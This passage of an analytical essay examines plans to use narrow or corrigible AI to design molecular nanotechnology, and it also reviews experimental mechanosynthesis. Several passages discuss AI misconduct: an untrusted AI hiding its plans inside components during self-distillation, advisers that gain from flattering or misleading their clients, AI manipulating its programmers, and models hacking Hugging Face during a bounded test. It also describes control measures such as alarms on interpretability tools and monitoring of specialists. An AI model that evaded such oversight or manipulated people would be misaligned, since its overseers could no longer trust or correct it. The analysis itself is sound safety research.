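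If Christiano is right, an AI needs a good model of people even to follow orders safely. That would be a problem for the version of task-directed AGI closest to the nanotechnology plan, because that version leaves out such a model.

### An engineer that does not model minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands materials and technology extremely well but models minds in no more detail than a short list of approved models allows. Such an AI might still be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

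An AI kept ignorant of minds would be less dangerous in several ways. It would be poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would not simulate people in such detail that the simulations were themselves conscious, and it would not imagine distant superintelligences whose expected behaviour might influence it. If it were also kept ignorant of its own mind, it would find self-improvement harder.

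The builders would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a mind or, as the entry adds, anything that humans have partly affected. On Earth that includes a laboratory's timetable, the price of a chemical and the wording of the AI's instructions. One approach would have the AI detect such problems itself and pass them to an approved, simplified model of people. It would have to keep doing so even after it rewrote its own code. Another approach would use only algorithms that people already understand, with human monitors approving each new subject. But if the AI tried to start on a new subject involving people every second, the monitors would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

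Arbital concedes that the builders would still have to solve most of the problems of making a task-directed AGI safe. It claims only that the restriction might make those problems significantly easier.

Christiano also thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for safety, unless a very well-coordinated group took over the world or the world became very well coordinated. This is a good objection to the behaviorist design as a general way of building AI. It is weaker against a project that needs the AI for one job and already has a large lead, though few projects are likely to be in that position.

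He also doubted that the restriction would make the AI much safer. If an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way. A defender could answer that engineers often have to contain a fault they do not know how to remove. But the containment has to last for the whole job, and in Christiano's view the builders would be relying on a system whose aims they had already failed to get right.

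### Shrinking a learner

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed a way to control an AI's knowledge more thoroughly. He assumed that AI can rapidly improve AI, that nobody can see what the resulting systems contain, that commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway, and that nobody has fully solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. He wanted an interim method that would let people use the systems' problem-solving ability while working on a full solution.

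Drexler's central idea is to separate the ability to learn from what a system has learned. An infant learns very well but knows no chemistry. Drexler wants the AI equivalent, a superintelligent learner that knows almost nothing, so that its developers can decide what to teach it.

To get one, he uses the AI's ability to improve AI. He writes this as an operator with three inputs: an AI that does the rewriting, an AI for it to rewrite, and a measure of success.

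`Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter-AI`

In words, the base AI rewrites the object AI so that it performs better on a set of tasks. Drexler then keeps the tasks but changes what counts as an improvement:

`Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smaller)) → smaller-AI`

The new AI must still do well enough on the tasks, but the aim is now to make it as small as possible. In the last step, the initial AI applies this operation to its own design:

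`Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI`

MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description that fully specifies a system. The same step in the usual notation of optimisation would be:

minimise L(A), subject to S(A, t) ≥ s(t) for every test task t

Here L(A) is the length of system A's description, S(A, t) is its score on task t after studying the relevant material, and s(t) is the pass mark. Because the AI studies before each test, it can start out knowing no chemistry as long as it is able to learn it.

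The pressure to be short should therefore remove facts. A vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so the shortest learner will not contain one. Nor could it deduce one, since logic and mathematics give no clue whether it will encounter English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. The same applies to most of biology and history, and even to the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Mostly mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science should remain. A detailed plan for acting in the outside world should also disappear, because it would have to contain many facts about that world.

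The developers would then turn the empty learner into useful specialists:

1. They expand the learner by giving it general practice in learning, using material they have checked.
2. They make several copies and teach each one only what its specialty requires. Drexler calls this knowledge metering.
3. They can shrink each specialist again, keeping what its own tasks need. This can remove its ability to learn anything further.
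4. They return each specialist to a saved starting state after every task, so that it does not accumulate information from its work.
5. They connect the specialists into a system that can handle a whole problem.

Some of this was already normal practice in 2015. Researchers could write a compact learning program and train it on gigabytes of data, and they routinely saved copies during training.

Metering works only if the developers can judge what an AI could infer from the material they give it. Drexler admits that this can be extraordinarily hard. A set of aircraft drawings, for example, contains clues to the size of the human body, the density of air and the strength of gravity.

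The procedure also relies on an untrusted AI to do the shrinking, and an AI with plans of its own might hide them in parts that the learner needs. Drexler answers that the process could replace any needlessly complicated part with a new, compact one, even if nobody understood the old part. But this assumes that the AI doing the replacing is cooperative. He therefore assumes that AI will become able to improve AI before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can go back to an earlier, harmless version and start again from there. If neither is true, developers would be relying on a possibly dangerous AI to remove its own hidden plans.

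### One request, from sketch to design

Drexler's appendix shows how specialists could work together on engineering. Suppose an engineer wants a lighter cooling panel for a hypersonic aircraft.

The engineer describes the panel to a "chat-and-sketch bot", which can handle the engineer's language and the ordinary vocabulary of the field. The bot produces annotated diagrams and a table of requirements, such as the maximum weight and the heat the panel must carry away. A specification generator turns these into a formal description in physical terms. If two requirements conflict, an explainer translates the problem into terms the bot can discuss with the engineer.

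The formal description then goes to the part of the system that does the engineering. Design generators propose panels, sometimes starting from earlier designs in a catalogue. Evaluators score each proposal against the requirements and use a separate simulation service to test how it would behave. The generators revise the best candidates, and the cycle repeats until a design is good enough. A curator adds that design to the catalogue if it is new and performs well. The explainer and the bot present the design to the engineer.

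The engineering specialists don't need access to the conversation or knowledge of politics or psychology. They receive a physical problem and return a physical object. The catalogue also lets the system improve with experience, even though each specialist retains nothing from its previous jobs. The catalogue stores compact descriptions of designs, which should contain much less information about the outside world than a record of the jobs would.

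Drexler concedes that safe components can form a risky system. Human brains, engineering teams and market economies all get very broad abilities from specialised parts, and a network of AI specialists might too. He adds that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum, since both involve working out the means to an end. His techniques therefore cannot ensure safety by themselves. They do let people monitor the messages between specialists, which are in fixed technical formats.

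The architecture is better suited to designing a molecular machine than to the rest of a decisive act. A specialist could design a machine that cuts a particular material without needing any knowledge of governments. Stopping rival AI projects also requires working out where the chips are, how their owners will respond and what to do when the owners hide them. If people do that work themselves, the AI doesn't need that knowledge, but they would have to outwit their opponents without the AI's help.

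### Services in place of a single mind

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) relaxed the restriction on knowledge. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a picture of advanced AI as a growing collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks. One of the services is developing new services. The collection could eventually do anything an AGI could do, but no single system in it would have to be a general agent with goals for the world.

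Drexler's main example is translation. A good translator benefits from knowing history, chemistry and human motives, so an ideal translation system might know more about the world than any person does. In a 2018 talk of the same name, he described such a system as a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. He called it superintelligent but not an agent. Its safety comes from the task and from how developers select systems. A translator that used computation for anything except translating would be less efficient, so developers would tend to replace it.

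Drexler also considered systems that give advice, which could be dangerous if they learned to manipulate the people they advise. Suppose a client follows advice *a* with probability p(a), the result is then worth v(a), and the result of ignoring it is worth v₀. A developer who rewards the adviser for good results is rewarding:

p(a) · v(a) + (1 − p(a)) · v₀

The adviser can increase this by giving better advice, which raises v(a), or by flattering or misleading the client, which raises p(a). If the developer rewards only v(a), the expected result given that the client follows the advice, the adviser gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler warns that competition could still favour advisers that do gain from persuasion, because clients may prefer advice that appeals to them.

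The services picture fits some of what has happened since. Drexler expected AI to speed up its own development piecemeal, and AI now does most of the programming at the leading developers. But he also argued that general agents would add little of value, and companies have built very general systems anyway. Giving an AI a bounded task does not guarantee bounded behaviour either. During a cybersecurity test, which is a bounded task, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

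The change between 2015 and 2019 would make the nanotechnology plan's design system more practical, because developers would no longer have to keep it ignorant of the world. But they would also lose the assurance that the system, not knowing they existed, could not plan against them.

### An AGI that thinks only about nanotechnology

In 2022, Drexler recommended using focused AIs to build strong defences, and Yudkowsky replied with his own design. He would build one AGI and try to make it corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or shut it down. It would think only about nanotechnology and the single use its builders had in mind. It would start with no knowledge of AI design, its programmers or any other minds.

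The builders would also attach an alarm to whatever tools they had for seeing inside the AGI. If the AGI began to reason about minds, the alarm would go off. This would mean that their basic safety assumptions had failed, and they would have to close down the whole line of research. Yudkowsky warned against merely stopping that train of thought and carrying on, because sooner or later one would escape detection, perhaps the twentieth. For example, if the alarm catches each dangerous train of thought independently with a probability of 95%, the chance that it catches twenty in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

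Yudkowsky thought this was the best version of the plan and much safer than having AIs watch one another, but he still expected it to fail.

Another participant asked how anyone could know that the technology for a decisive act can be designed without thinking about minds. Yudkowsky responded by defending the physical possibility of nanotechnology, which leaves the question open. If the machines have to find and disable computers that people are trying to protect, someone must think about those people. The act Yudkowsky has in mind may avoid this problem, but nobody else can check because he hasn't named it.

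### Does skill at engineering spread?

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view also argue that no AI could be brilliant at nanotechnology and poor at everything else. Physics, chemistry and biology require many of the same skills, such as forming hypotheses, choosing informative experiments and noticing when a result does not fit. People do all the sciences with abilities that evolved for dealing with their everyday surroundings, and have no separate brain machinery for each one. Since these skills transfer so easily between sciences, they might also transfer to understanding people.

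In late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which of these operations nanotechnology would need. Yudkowsky expected it to require new abstract concepts, as steam engines had required an understanding of quantities of heat. The inventor would have to abandon old generalisations, find new ways to represent a problem and decide which questions to ask, in fields where simulating a billion training examples is impractical. Yudkowsky asked why a system that powerful would not also notice that the world contains humans. He said AlphaFold lacked both the necessary concepts and the machinery to invent them.

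Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems. For instance, they might train one AI to produce the simulations that another needs. Yudkowsky answered that this would not overcome a shortage of data, because a civilisation without enough examples to train the first system would not have enough to train the second.

The evidence from human brains is weaker than it may seem, because nobody designed them for science. They weren't designed for chess either, and a chess program can beat the best players with far less computation than a brain performs. A system built for engineering from the start might likewise need much less general intelligence than a human engineer. Ngo pointed out that people of low ability also have general intelligence but do not make scientific discoveries. He thought it would be a surprising coincidence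 if the limit of narrow AI fell in the small gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky guessed that the limit lay below that gap, which would make narrow AI worse at science than even the least able people.

Both men expected mathematics to need shallower thinking than science does. Yudkowsky remarked that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The best score in July 2025 had been about 5%. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved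 math's most famous problem* (November 2026) describes how he found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The proof is written in Lean, a proof-checking language, and the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Mathematics should be one of the best fields for a narrow AI, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check every step of a proof. But general models got these results. Broad training may help even with specialised work, or general models may be ahead simply because companies have put most of their money into them. The results don't show which explanation is right, but in either case the AI that is best at mathematics also knows a great deal about people.

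Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested the first explanation directly in a very simple setting. They gave small neural networks a string of 64 ones and zeros, plus four extra digits indicating which problem to solve, but didn't tell them which of the 64 digits mattered for each problem. In each easy problem, the network had to say whether four particular digits contained an odd or an even number of ones. The hard problem asked the same about all sixteen digits used in the easy problems.

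Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard problems together, 27 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. Another 40 trained on the hard problem alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. The number of possible combinations helps explain the difference. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four easy answers can combine them instead of finding all 16 digits at once.

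So a narrow skill may depend on broader training. Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is contrived and that many real skills do not require such training. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to learn from a large body of text. Nanotechnology could resemble either case. An AI that designs molecular machines needs to learn chemistry and physics first, but it is less clear that it needs to learn from unrelated text such as novels.

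They also tried to make general networks narrow by removing parts. In the small networks, two unrelated skills were often tangled together. When the researchers removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one skill, they could often still recover some of the other. After a further round of training that penalised unnecessary connections, the unwanted skill did not come back. The results were less clear for a language model with about a billion parameters that they cut down to work on Python code. Removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model has no distinct group of Python neurons. The researchers did not check what else the smaller model could still do.

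They end by asking whether a model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills or a single method that works on everything, and much of this dispute depends on the answer. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to extract the useful ones, but if there is a single method, an equally strong narrow AI may be hard to make.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also leave unwanted material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to bioweapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). One model saw all the data, and the others were trained on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8.4% of the main training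 data. A milder filter sent some of these documents to a second program, which kept those that looked harmless.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

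This is the best evidence that something like Drexler's knowledge metering can work. But the test measured whether the models knew certain facts, and these were small models that could not have designed a weapon anyway. The filtered models also answered questions about the missing knowledge well when the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract. An additional technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences survived both further training and supplied text. An AI working on nanotechnology would have to read experimental results throughout a long project, so it would keep receiving new information about the world. Drexler's resets would erase that information only at the end of each task.

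Filtering reduced one model's hacking skill much less. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

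The difference probably comes from the kind of ability involved. A model cannot easily work out the properties of a virus it has never read about, but one that is very good at programming can work out a lot about breaking into computers, because hacking mostly consists of understanding software and noticing mistakes in it. The abilities that worry Yudkowsky, such as deceiving people and planning against them, seem more like hacking than like knowledge of viruses. They would also be harder to filter out, because a filter for everything that reveals how people think would discard most of what people have written, while the strictest biology filter discarded about a twelfth of the documents.

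### Would a narrow system come first?

Even if a narrow AI could design decisive technology, it would have to do so before somebody else built a dangerous general one. One participant in the 2022 exchange doubted that careful researchers could manage this, and guessed that it would take at least a hundred times the resources going into general systems. The participant compared building general systems to breeding animals, which is far easier than designing an organism from scratch.

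The factor of a hundred is only a guess, but developments since Turchin's 2018 paper support the direction. General models now lead even in mathematics, although Turchin expected narrow ones to stay ahead. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best system in almost any field is now a general one, and that most specialised models are general models with extra training. When they compared ways of making a small model for Python code, they tentatively found that cutting down a general model took much less data than training a new one. Drexler's 2015 method also starts with a superintelligent general learner.

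This order of events does not rule the plan out. Today's general models cannot yet take over the world, so a project could try to turn one into a specialist before anyone builds a model that can. It would have to hurry, and its rivals could start from models nearly as good. More likely, the project would skip the difficult work of narrowing and give a strong general model a narrow job. Its builders would then be using task-directed AGI. They would depend on the model to stay within its orders, which they had hoped to avoid by choosing a narrow AI.

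## Could molecular nanotechnology work, and how close is it?

Nanotechnology can give an AI's owners power only if the machines they want are physically possible, whatever kind of AI designs them. Drexler made the technical case that they are in his 1991 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and then in a 1992 textbook, *Nanosystems*. He proposed machines that hold reactive molecules, carry them to chosen positions and press them into place until they bond. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's main claims. A single device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (a ten-billionth of a metre), roughly the width of a small atom, and would perform more than a million operations a second. A system of such devices could make a kilogram of products in under three hours, and a production system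 could double in size in the same time. These claims are all based on calculations, and nobody has built any of the devices.

Most of what people now call nanotechnology is not molecular nanotechnology. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, that the word often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science and the making of very small devices. For example, manufacturers produce carbon nanotubes and sunscreen particles in bulk, without machines that position each molecule.

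Living cells come closer. Their ribosomes build proteins by joining amino acids one at a time in the order that a genetic message specifies, so molecular machines can make products with every atom in its proper place. But a ribosome is soft, works in water and relies on random motion to bring it the next amino acid. Nothing in biology works like Drexler's machines, which would be stiff, operate in a vacuum and build diamond-like solids.

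### Placing one part

Drexler compares the tool at the end of an assembler's arm to a rivet gun. The tool comes loaded with a few atoms, held on by chemical bonds. The arm presses these atoms against the object under construction, a new bond forms, and the arm pulls back without them. It then swaps the empty tool for a loaded one. In the account that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, Drexler argues that atoms are either bonded or not, so each step either succeeds perfectly or fails completely, and small inaccuracies can't add up as they do in an ordinary factory.

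The energy comes partly from the reaction and partly from the motion of the arm. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, calculated both for a simple case in which a molecule pulls one hydrogen atom off a silicon surface. The atom has about 2 electronvolts less energy on the molecule than on the silicon, so the transfer releases energy overall. But when the molecule and the surface are far apart, there is an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts between them, far more than the atom could get from heat in a very cold microscope. As they move closer together, the barrier shrinks, and at a certain distance it disappears and the atom moves across.

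Adding an atom is harder than removing one, because the tool has to release the atom. When the arm pulls the tool back, it stretches several bonds at once, and the wrong one may break.

Heat causes another kind of error by making the arm shake. The typical size of the shaking is

σ = √(kT / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Straying by the length of a carbon bond, 0.154 nanometres, would take about 29 times the thermal energy kT, and the odds of that are roughly e⁻²⁹, or less than one in a trillion. Drexler's own figure for a well-designed arm is one error in a trillion.

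That figure assumes only a large displacement does harm. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond would probably require an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres. The same arm would stray by more than 0.05 nanometres in a given direction about 1% of the time. An engineer would need a stiffer arm, a colder one, or a reaction that pulls a slightly misplaced part into position. Cooling the arm from room temperature to 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, reduces the shaking almost ninefold, which is one reason experimenters work at such temperatures.

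### From one machine to 69 billion

The technology looks decisive because of a calculation that Drexler published in 1986. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes it, a machine able to copy itself would need several arms, a tape of instructions and a simple computer, which together come to less than 150 million atoms. Drexler allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The copies also make copies, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings:

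2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

Sixty-nine billion machines would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams altogether if they consist mostly of carbon. But their total mass would pass a tonne at the 66th doubling, after a little over 18 hours. On this reckoning, a group that got its first replicator a day before its rivals would have tonnes of machinery before its rivals had any.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler replaced the free-floating replicator with a desktop factory full of specialised machines, none of which can copy itself alone. Small machines make tiny blocks, larger machines join these into bigger ones, and after ten stages the factory delivers an object weighing about a kilogram. One cycle takes about an hour. If the factory can make all its own components, it can make another factory in that time, and 20 doublings would turn one kilogram into more than 1,000 tonnes.

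The doubling calculation leaves out the materials, energy and instructions that Drexler himself said assemblers would need. His replicators float in a special chemical bath that supplies fuel and raw materials. To grow from half a tonne to a tonne in 1,000 seconds, they would need half a kilogram of the right molecules every second, delivered to every machine. Outside the bath, they would have to make those molecules from whatever they found. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, points out that bacteria depend on the surrounding food web. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which copies itself slowly, and that a replicator probably has to give up speed to gain generality.

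The machines would also get hot. Suppose that placing each atom releases one electronvolt, half the energy that the hydrogen transfer gives off. Growing from half a tonne of carbon machinery to a tonne in 1,000 seconds would then produce about four megawatts of heat, as much as 2,000 domestic fan heaters. Drexler addressed the problem in *Nanosystems*, which has a chapter on energy losses and a section on cooling, but a factory can pump coolant through itself more easily than a loose swarm can. Robert Freitas, who has worked closely with Drexler, argued that a runaway swarm could not take the world by surprise because of the heat it would produce. According to Rintamaki, Freitas thought the heat would make the swarm easy to detect and stop.

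Errors also slow the doubling. Drexler's simplest assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts at about 20 million atoms, was supposed to tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each operation places one atom, about four copies in five would be perfect. If the faulty copies did nothing, ten hours of doubling at the earlier speed would yield about 1.5 billion machines. If half the copies failed, the total would be only 2.2 million.

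A billion assemblers are useless until they stop copying themselves and start making something else. Their owner therefore needs a way to send them new instructions, collect what they make and deal with any that don't respond. Chris Phoenix, an engineer sympathetic to Drexler's ideas, complained in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that earlier theoretical work had given only "incomplete and fragmentary answers" about how anyone would use such devices in practice.

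Estimates of how fast such systems could multiply depend heavily on their assumptions. J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* gives a more cautious one, for a simple system that takes about 28 hours and 100 billion steps to copy itself. After 60 generations, or 69 days, there would be a billion billion of them. Together they could perform 10²⁰ deposition reactions a second, which Hall took as the threshold for making products large enough to see and handle. If each reaction adds one carbon atom, that comes to about 170 grams a day. Growth would still be exponential, and output would reach tonnes a day within a few more weeks, but rivals would have more than two months to notice and respond.

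### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attack on the idea came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon). In September 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that assemblers could never work. Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* appeared in the same issue.

Smalley made two objections, known as the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. First, he argued that to control a reaction, a machine must control the atom it is adding and the ten or so atoms around the site. It would need a finger for each, and because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would not all fit. Second, he argued that an atom will often bond to the finger holding it and fail to release.

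Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them. According to Rintamaki's summary, Drexler thought a machine would have to handle only about three atoms at the site, not ten. He answered the sticky-fingers objection by citing experiments in which people had already placed single atoms.

Drexler and Smalley ended their argument in December 2003 in *Nanotechnology*, a cover story in the trade magazine C&EN. Smalley now accepted that enzymes control reactions precisely, and used this as an argument against Drexler. Pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, he said, but seldom the one you want. To get the right one, you need a large group of atoms to guide the molecules, "something very much like an enzyme". Sceptics still quote this passage, for instance in *grey goo is unlikely*. Enzymes work in water, Smalley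 added, and nothing that works in water will build silicon or steel. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning does the job that water and random motion do in a cell.

Drexler had the stronger case in the original argument, because a single successful experiment refutes an objection that rules out all positional chemistry. Smalley's later point is harder to dismiss because it concerns how often the right reaction happens, which has to be measured for each reaction. Rintamaki also thinks Drexler won, but notes that US government money went almost entirely to the chemistry Smalley favoured. Few people were working on Drexler's approach, so the slow progress since then is weaker evidence against him than it looks.

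*A Matter of Size*, the US National Research Council's 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme, concluded that people could calculate the performance of Drexler's machines but could not reliably predict which reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies anyone would achieve. It did not call the machines impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the models. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* still reported "little consensus" about the technology's feasibility.

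The physicist Richard Jones gave more specific reasons for doubt in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. Drexler's designs are scaled-down versions of ordinary machines, but at the nanoscale surfaces cling together strongly and everything shakes. Jones expected these effects to cause serious trouble for machines operating in ordinary conditions rather than in a very cold vacuum. Rintamaki replies that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with positional uncertainty and error correction. The book has long chapters on both, but their analysis can't account for any effects that its model leaves out.

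Jones also saw "a huge gap in the implementation pathway". Drexler wanted to start with soft machines like those in biology and work towards hard ones, although it was unclear how anyone would get from one to the other. Freitas and Ralph Merkle preferred to build hard structures directly. They begin their list of unsolved problems, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, by acknowledging that there are "a great many".

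### The argument from bacteria

Yudkowsky argues that self-copying molecular machinery is possible because it already exists in nature. Bacteria are microscopic factories that copy themselves, and algae do it with little more than sunlight, air, water and some minerals. He adds that evolution had to work with proteins, which rely largely on weak forces to keep their shape, while diamond gets its strength from a dense network of covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. An engineer who can choose other materials should therefore be able to make machines that are much stronger than cells and hold much more energy. The diamond-like "bacteria" in his scenarios are meant to combine the self-copying of living cells with the advantages of these stronger materials.

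Bacteria show that soft machines can copy themselves in water, and diamond shows that a stronger material exists, but neither shows that a machine made of the stronger material can copy itself. Cells already use covalent bonds, which run along the whole length of a protein chain. The weak forces let that chain fold itself into a working machine. A diamond gear can't form by folding, so some other machine has to build it.

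Szabo suggests that diamond-like parts may leave the designer too few options. If someone worked out every placement in detail, they might find that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms can copy itself. He offers no proof, but nobody has produced a complete design that would refute the idea.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated how far the research had got. The author is a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, and consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had obtained public funding to test Drexler's kind of chemistry. Freitas and Merkle had published a set of proposed tools for building diamond in 2008, but it was a theoretical study, and Rintamaki found no published experiments that followed directly from it. titotal concluded that the field had largely stalled and that an AI was very unlikely to invent such machines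 in a short time.

One critic called the essay a non sequitur because it did nothing to settle the wider disagreement about AI. titotal replied that it examined only one method that Yudkowsky had proposed. That is fair, but the essay's argument about nanotechnology matters more for the plan to prevent dangerous AI than for the warning about it, because a hostile superintelligence could use many other methods, while a project that relies entirely on nanotechnology would fail without it. Another commenter suggested hybrids of biological and rigid machinery, which might avoid some of the problems of pure diamond but would be further from the designs for which Drexler did his calculations.

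### What experimenters have built

People have been moving single atoms since 1990, when Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface at 4 kelvin. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a tiny electric current between a sharp tip and a surface. The xenon atoms only rested on the nickel, but building a solid requires making and breaking strong bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group did that by mechanical contact alone, removing single silicon atoms from a surface and putting others back at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki considers the 2003 experiment one of the most important in the field. In 2008 a team that included two members of the Japanese group made patterns at room temperature by swapping atoms between the tip and the surface.

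Other researchers have built devices from DNA, which folds into shapes that chemists can choose in advance. In 2010 Hongzhou Gu, Nadrian Seeman and colleagues built an assembly line on which a walking DNA device collected gold particles from three stations. Each station could either release its particle or keep it, so the line could make eight different products. *Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots* (Feng Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a device about 100 nanometres across that picks up parts, lines them up for welding with ultraviolet light and releases the result. It can also make copies of itself. But it cannot make its own materials, so the researchers supply the DNA parts ready-made, and they drive each step by changing the temperature and the light. The parts it positions each contain many atoms.

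The newest results on placing atoms come from the company CBN, in work co-authored by Freitas and Merkle. CBN inverts the usual microscope setup because the exact shape of a metal tip is hard to know. It scatters tall molecules of known structure on a surface and uses each one as a tip. A flat silicon chip above them is the building site. The molecules are used both to image the site and to supply or remove atoms. After using one molecule, the operators move the chip to a fresh one.

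In December 2025, Barrera and colleagues reported removing a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts. There was no voltage between the two sides, so the motion and the chemistry removed the atoms.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added atoms. They covered a silicon surface with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms where they wanted to build. Another pulse removed a protective iodine atom from the tool, exposing a pair of carbon atoms. They switched off the voltage and brought the tool and surface together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking an image after each step, until the image changed. According to their simulations, the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon, the pair detaches from the tool as the tool retracts,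 and the pair then tips over to form a second bond.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They repeated it to draw an X from nine pairs (18 carbon atoms). They also added a second pair to one already on the surface, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. The most difficult of the four steps they counted was completing two such chains side by side, which succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

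The sticky fingers problem therefore does not make this kind of chemistry impossible, but Smalley was right that a reaction's surroundings matter. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, and it delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. It often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Because of these errors, they could aim for a particular structure over only about five steps when using simple up-and-down motions.

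They then designed a tool for removing silicon. The main change was to replace one germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond holding the tip. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and the researchers used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms. When they dislodged an extra atom by mistake, they could sometimes pick it up too, a simple form of error correction. Still, 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%, and confirming a rate of one in a trillion would take vastly more trials.

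The experiments also show why calculations alone are not enough. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool placing it was slightly stronger than its new bond to the silicon, at 5.200 against 5.139 electronvolts. From those numbers alone, one would expect the tool to keep its carbon more often than not, but in practice it nearly always released it. The discrepancy was helpful in this case, but building a machine with millions of parts would involve a great many steps with similarly small energy differences.

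CBN hopes to make money from this work, and outsiders have to ask the company for the data behind Blue and colleagues' paper. The researchers also identify the structures by comparing microscope images with simulations, so some details of the bonding remain uncertain. Even if every identification is right, the work is still very far from Drexler's machines.

| | What Drexler calculated | What experimenters have published |
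|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over a million operations a second for each device | One transfer at a time, with a new image after each approach |
| Errors | One in a trillion operations | 13 in 197 for the simplest carbon placement |
| Size | About 20 million atoms for the simplest assembler | 18 carbon atoms in the largest carbon pattern |
| Moving parts | About 100 in the simplest assembler | None built by placing atoms |
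| Self-copying | A one-kilogram factory in about an hour | Only DNA devices, from ready-made parts |

At a success rate of 93%, the chance of placing 100 pairs of atoms in a row without a mistake is about one in a thousand. Placement is also far too slow. If an operator could place a pair every minute, nonstop and without failing, 20 million atoms would take 19 years. An assembler's tiny arms are meant to move much faster than a laboratory microscope, but somebody has to build the first arm with slow tools or find a way to grow it.

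### When might it arrive?

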